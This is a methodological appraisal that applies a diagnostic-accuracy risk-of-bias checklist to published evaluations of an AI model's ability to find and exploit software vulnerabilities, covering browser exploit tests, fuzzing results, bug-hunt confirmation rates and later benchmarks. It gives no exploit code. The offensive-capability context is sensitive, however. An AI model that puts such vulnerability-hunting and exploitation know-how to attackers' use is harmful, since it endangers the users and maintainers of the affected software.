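QUADAS-2 rated whole studies. Rating each estimate separately allows for a study that contains one trustworthy number and one doubtful one.

An estimate has a high risk of bias if faults in the study may have made it wrong. It raises concerns about applicability if it may be correct but answers a different question from the reviewers' own. Reviewers judge bias in four domains (participants, index test, target condition and analysis) and applicability in the first three. They describe the ideal trial beforehand so that they can compare each real study with a fixed standard.

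### The claim and the ideal study

This section appraises Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview is much better than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 at finding unknown flaws in software (discovery) and at writing code that uses a flaw to do something unauthorised (exploitation). Mythos Preview has at least one confirmed success at each skill, which is enough to show that it can sometimes do both. The biases matter when estimating how often it succeeds and how far it surpasses older models.

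In the ideal study, evaluators would draw a random sample from a stated population of software, run both models with the same tools at several budgets, and count every run. Experts would check every reported flaw without knowing which model had reported it. They would also search a random sample of the code where the models had found nothing. Exploits would have to work against normal defences.

Nobody knows all the flaws in a large program, so the search of cleared code would be incomplete. Evaluators could plant flaws, or wait to see what others find, as doctors follow up patients who test negative.

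### Three estimates and their ratings

Anthropic published the results in a technical post, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, and in the model's system card, a safety report issued with the model. Three results support most of the claim:

- **Firefox test.** Models received crashes from an old version of the browser's JavaScript engine and tried to write exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.
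- **OSS-Fuzz test.** Models tried to crash about a thousand open-source projects, and Anthropic graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview reached the top level, complete control of the program's execution, on ten targets. Opus 4.6 never did.
- **Bug hunt.** Mythos Preview searched real software for unknown flaws. Human reviewers agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, and Anthropic estimated from this that it had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

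| Risk of bias | Firefox test | OSS-Fuzz test | Bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Unclear | Low | High |
| Index test | Unclear | Low | High |
| Target condition | Low | Unclear | High |
| Analysis | High | Low | High |
| Overall | High | Unclear | High |

### Participants: the software and the flaws

The Firefox test used 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered. Flaws from another source might have been easier or harder to exploit, so any error could run in either direction. In the OSS-Fuzz test, Anthropic ran each model on the same set of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a test can feed data into a program, so selection is unlikely to have favoured one model.

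In the bug hunt, Anthropic's researchers concentrated on memory-handling errors, partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically and partly because the team knew them well. Within each project, Claude rated files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and the search began with the most promising. Searching in this order is a sensible way to find flaws, but it makes the yield per run higher than it would be on an average file. The focus on memory errors also probably makes the model's reports look more reliable than they would be for logic errors, in which a program permits something its designers meant to forbid. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot validate logic errors nearly as well.

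A smaller exercise shows how much the choice of cases matters. Anthropic gave the model 100 known flaws in Linux, the model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those succeeded. It therefore exploited at least 21 of the 40, but that could be as few as 21 of the original 100. The higher rate is relevant when an attacker can choose which flaws to exploit, while the lower one is a better Guide to how often the model would succeed on flaws in general.

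### Index test: tools and budget

Anthropic's system card states that the Firefox test ran with the model's built-in thinking off and effort at the default setting, although the model had a separate tool for reasoning between steps. More effort might have raised the score, so this setup probably understates the model's ability. The setup's effect on the gap between models is unclear.

The OSS-Fuzz test allowed one run per entry point. That understates what either model could do with repeated tries, but it treats them equally.

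The budget is the main weakness of the bug hunt as evidence of a leap. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD for under $20,000, and several hundred on the video software FFmpeg for about $10,000. Carlini and colleagues give no results for Opus 4.6 on the same projects at the same cost, though they mention that it too had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. Some of Mythos Preview's extra findings may therefore come from a bigger search, which would exaggerate the improvement. They do warn that it is misleading to cite the cost of the run that found the most serious OpenBSD flaw, which was under $50, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

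### Target condition: how Anthropic confirmed success

To pass the Firefox test, a model had to copy a secret file, which it could do only by running its own code. This check is objective and has a low risk of bias. Its applicability to attacks on real users is a greater concern, because the test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences. The score therefore overstates what the same exploits would achieve against a complete browser.

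In the OSS-Fuzz test, a crash is easy to observe, but Carlini and colleagues do not explain who or what assigned the levels. With only ten results at the top level, a few grading errors would matter.

The bug hunt required deciding whether each flaw was real and whether it was serious. The first decision is fairly reliable for memory errors. All 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had earlier reported in Firefox turned out to be real. Severity takes more judgement. A second copy of Mythos Preview first filtered the reports, and human contractors then rated the selected ones. The post does not make clear whether the contractors saw Claude's rating before choosing their own. If they did, review bias could have raised the 89% agreement.

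Later checks were less favourable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that gave selected organisations access to the model, reports that by May reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. If exact agreement had stayed at 89%, at least 89% would have kept a high or critical rating.

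The gap was wider when software maintainers did the rating. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), Claude put 91.5% of the findings that both had rated in the top two levels, and the maintainers put 51.3% there. Maintainers know how people use their software, but they may play down its flaws, and they had rated only a minority of the findings. Both comparisons suggest that the April figure overstated how many serious flaws the model had found.

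Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also doubts that so many findings were real, because Anthropic's public ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence, because an entry may count as withdrawn if someone else had already reported the flaw or if an edit gave it a new entry (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

### Analysis: what Anthropic counted and left out

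The system card describes 250 trials in the Firefox test, so 181 successes would be a rate of 72%. But almost every success relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash the model started from, so the trials were close to repetitions of one task. Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably. Comparing 181 successes with 2 therefore exaggerates how many more flaws the newer model can exploit, although it does show a large gain in reliability. Anthropic disclosed this and repeated the test without the two bugs. Mythos Preview still led, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than before, apparently because it no longer worked on bugs it could identify but not exploit.

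In the OSS-Fuzz analysis, all ten cases that reached the top level came from Mythos Preview. If both models had been equally likely to reach that level, the chance of this result would be about one in a thousand. At the two lowest levels, Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6. Several crashes can share one cause, so there may be fewer flaws than crashes. The results still suggest that Mythos Preview improved less on Opus 4.6 at reaching faults than at exploiting them.

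For the bug hunt, the May update supplies the numbers for a QUADAS-3 flow diagram:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings in open-source projects | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by reviewers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Begg and Greenes make the same substitution for unchecked patients. It assumes that the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones. Without that assumption, the number of serious flaws among the 6,202 could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544. If the reviewers took the most serious-looking findings first, the projection is too high. On the other hand, the projection leaves out any serious flaws among the 16,817 findings that the model rated lower.

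By November, external firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 findings and confirmed 94.2% of those as real, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). These figures cover all severity levels and several Claude models, so they do not show that Mythos Preview became more accurate after May.

The published rates also cover only reports that passed the model's own filter. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that the rate of false alarms in the unfiltered output is unknown. That rate matters for judging the model's raw accuracy, but the filtered rate is more relevant to misuse because an attacker could run the same filter. The discarded reports would still add to the attacker's costs.

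Missed flaws are harder to study, but the data-transfer program curl offers a small example. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl as confirmed, and curl's own security team judged all of them. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote on daniel.haxx.se (2026) that one was a low-severity vulnerability, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. Stanislav Fort of the security startup AISLE later said his company had found six more vulnerabilities in curl that Mythos Preview had missed. If all six were in the code that the model searched, it found at most one in seven of the vulnerabilities there. This shows that Mythos Preview can miss real flaws, but the ratio is weak evidence about ordinary software, because Fort has a commercial interest in the comparison and curl is among the most heavily audited programs.

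### Comparison with Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) separated the same two skills. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

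To assess vulnerability discovery, Epoch AI examined records of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations. The totals were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more searching. It concluded that the practical gain in discovery was unclear.

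The checklist leads to nearly the same division. The OSS-Fuzz test compares models fairly and finds a clear gain in exploitation, while the bug hunt lacks the equal-budget comparison needed to support a claim about discovery. Anyone who applies the checklist now knows how the later checks turned out, which is a form of review bias. A reader in April could have seen the missing comparison and the two dominant Firefox bugs, but not the drop in confirmed severity.

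Epoch AI also suggests that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery lies in fewer false positives and better judgement of severity. The reviewers' and maintainers' ratings give some reason to doubt the claim about severity, but they do not refute it, because nobody has published comparable figures for an earlier model.

Two benchmarks released after April strengthened the case on exploitation. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on both. ExploitBench gives models 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, with the engine's own sandbox in place. Every model had the same scaffold and a limit of 300 turns, and a program scored the attempts. Mythos Preview gained full control on 21 of the flaws, and no other model using that scaffold gained full control on any. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but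 the benchmark's developers verified the results.

ExploitGym has 898 flaws and a two-hour limit, and the number of successes depends on how the target condition is defined. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks using the intended flaw and on 226 using any flaw. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 and 36, so Mythos Preview's lead was about tenfold by the first definition and sixfold by the second. An attacker would not care which flaw worked, so the broader definition fits the threat better.

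### What the checklist missed

None of the checklist's four domains directly addresses whether a test is too easy. Mythos Preview solved every task it attempted on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, in all ten trials. Anthropic had left out 5 of the 40 tasks for technical reasons, which an appraiser would note under the analysis domain. The perfect score was a larger problem than the omitted tasks, because two models that both score near 100% can differ greatly in ability. Epoch AI gives this as one reason some people thought GPT-5.5 was as strong as Mythos Preview.

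Another reason was that there were two versions of Mythos Preview, and some benchmark results came from an early one that really was close to GPT-5.5. The system card mentioned that outside testers had used an early snapshot, so an appraiser could have flagged the issue but couldn't have told how large it was.

Outside tests show how much the model version could matter. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles. The model also completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts, but it could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. Anthropic's system card described a failure on a simulation of this kind as a bound on the model's improvement. UK AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of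 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Neither simulation had active defenders, so success does not establish that the model could break into a well-protected network.

### The missing facts and a current reporting scheme

A few more facts would settle most of the unclear and high ratings. *Evaluation Cards*, one of the broadest of several reporting schemes for AI evaluations, combines details of a benchmark, a test run and a model into one record. Its framework, drawn from 52 papers, covers design, preparation, execution, later maintenance and publication. Automatic signals flag missing settings, incomplete documentation, results reported only by the developer, and scores that are not comparable.

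| Missing fact | What it would settle | Coverage in *Evaluation Cards* |
|---|---|---|
| An older model's results on the same projects at the same cost | Whether discovery improved | Flags differences in setup, but only between published results |
| How reviewers chose which findings to check, and how many the filter removed | Whether the checked findings were typical | No automatic signal |
| Who assigned each severity rating or crash level, and what they already knew | Whether review bias raised agreement | A general heading for scoring and validation |
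| Which flaw each successful attempt used | How many flaws the model can exploit | Requires results for individual attempts |
| What a second search found in code the model had cleared | How many flaws the model misses | No automatic signal |
| The exact model version, reasoning setting and token limit | Whether results are comparable | Covered |

The scheme is strongest on settings and on separating different measurements. For example, it would list ExploitGym's two success counts as separate metrics. It is weaker on how people verified the results, partly because its makers chose to include only items likely to appear in published documents. They left decisions made before and during a run to other records, such as preregistration.

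Publishing the result of each attempt would fill one of the gaps. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many faults in a benchmark cannot be diagnosed from its overall score, and propose publishing the response and score for every item. With such data, outsiders could have verified that two bugs accounted for most of the Firefox successes. A full record of a working exploit could help attackers while the flaw remains unpatched, so a developer could publish a code number for each flaw and release the details later.

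A scheme also depends on developers supplying the information, and most published results lack basic settings, as those on MMLU-Pro did. *Evaluation Cards* applied its scheme to about 100,000 results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the scheme's 5% threshold about half the time.
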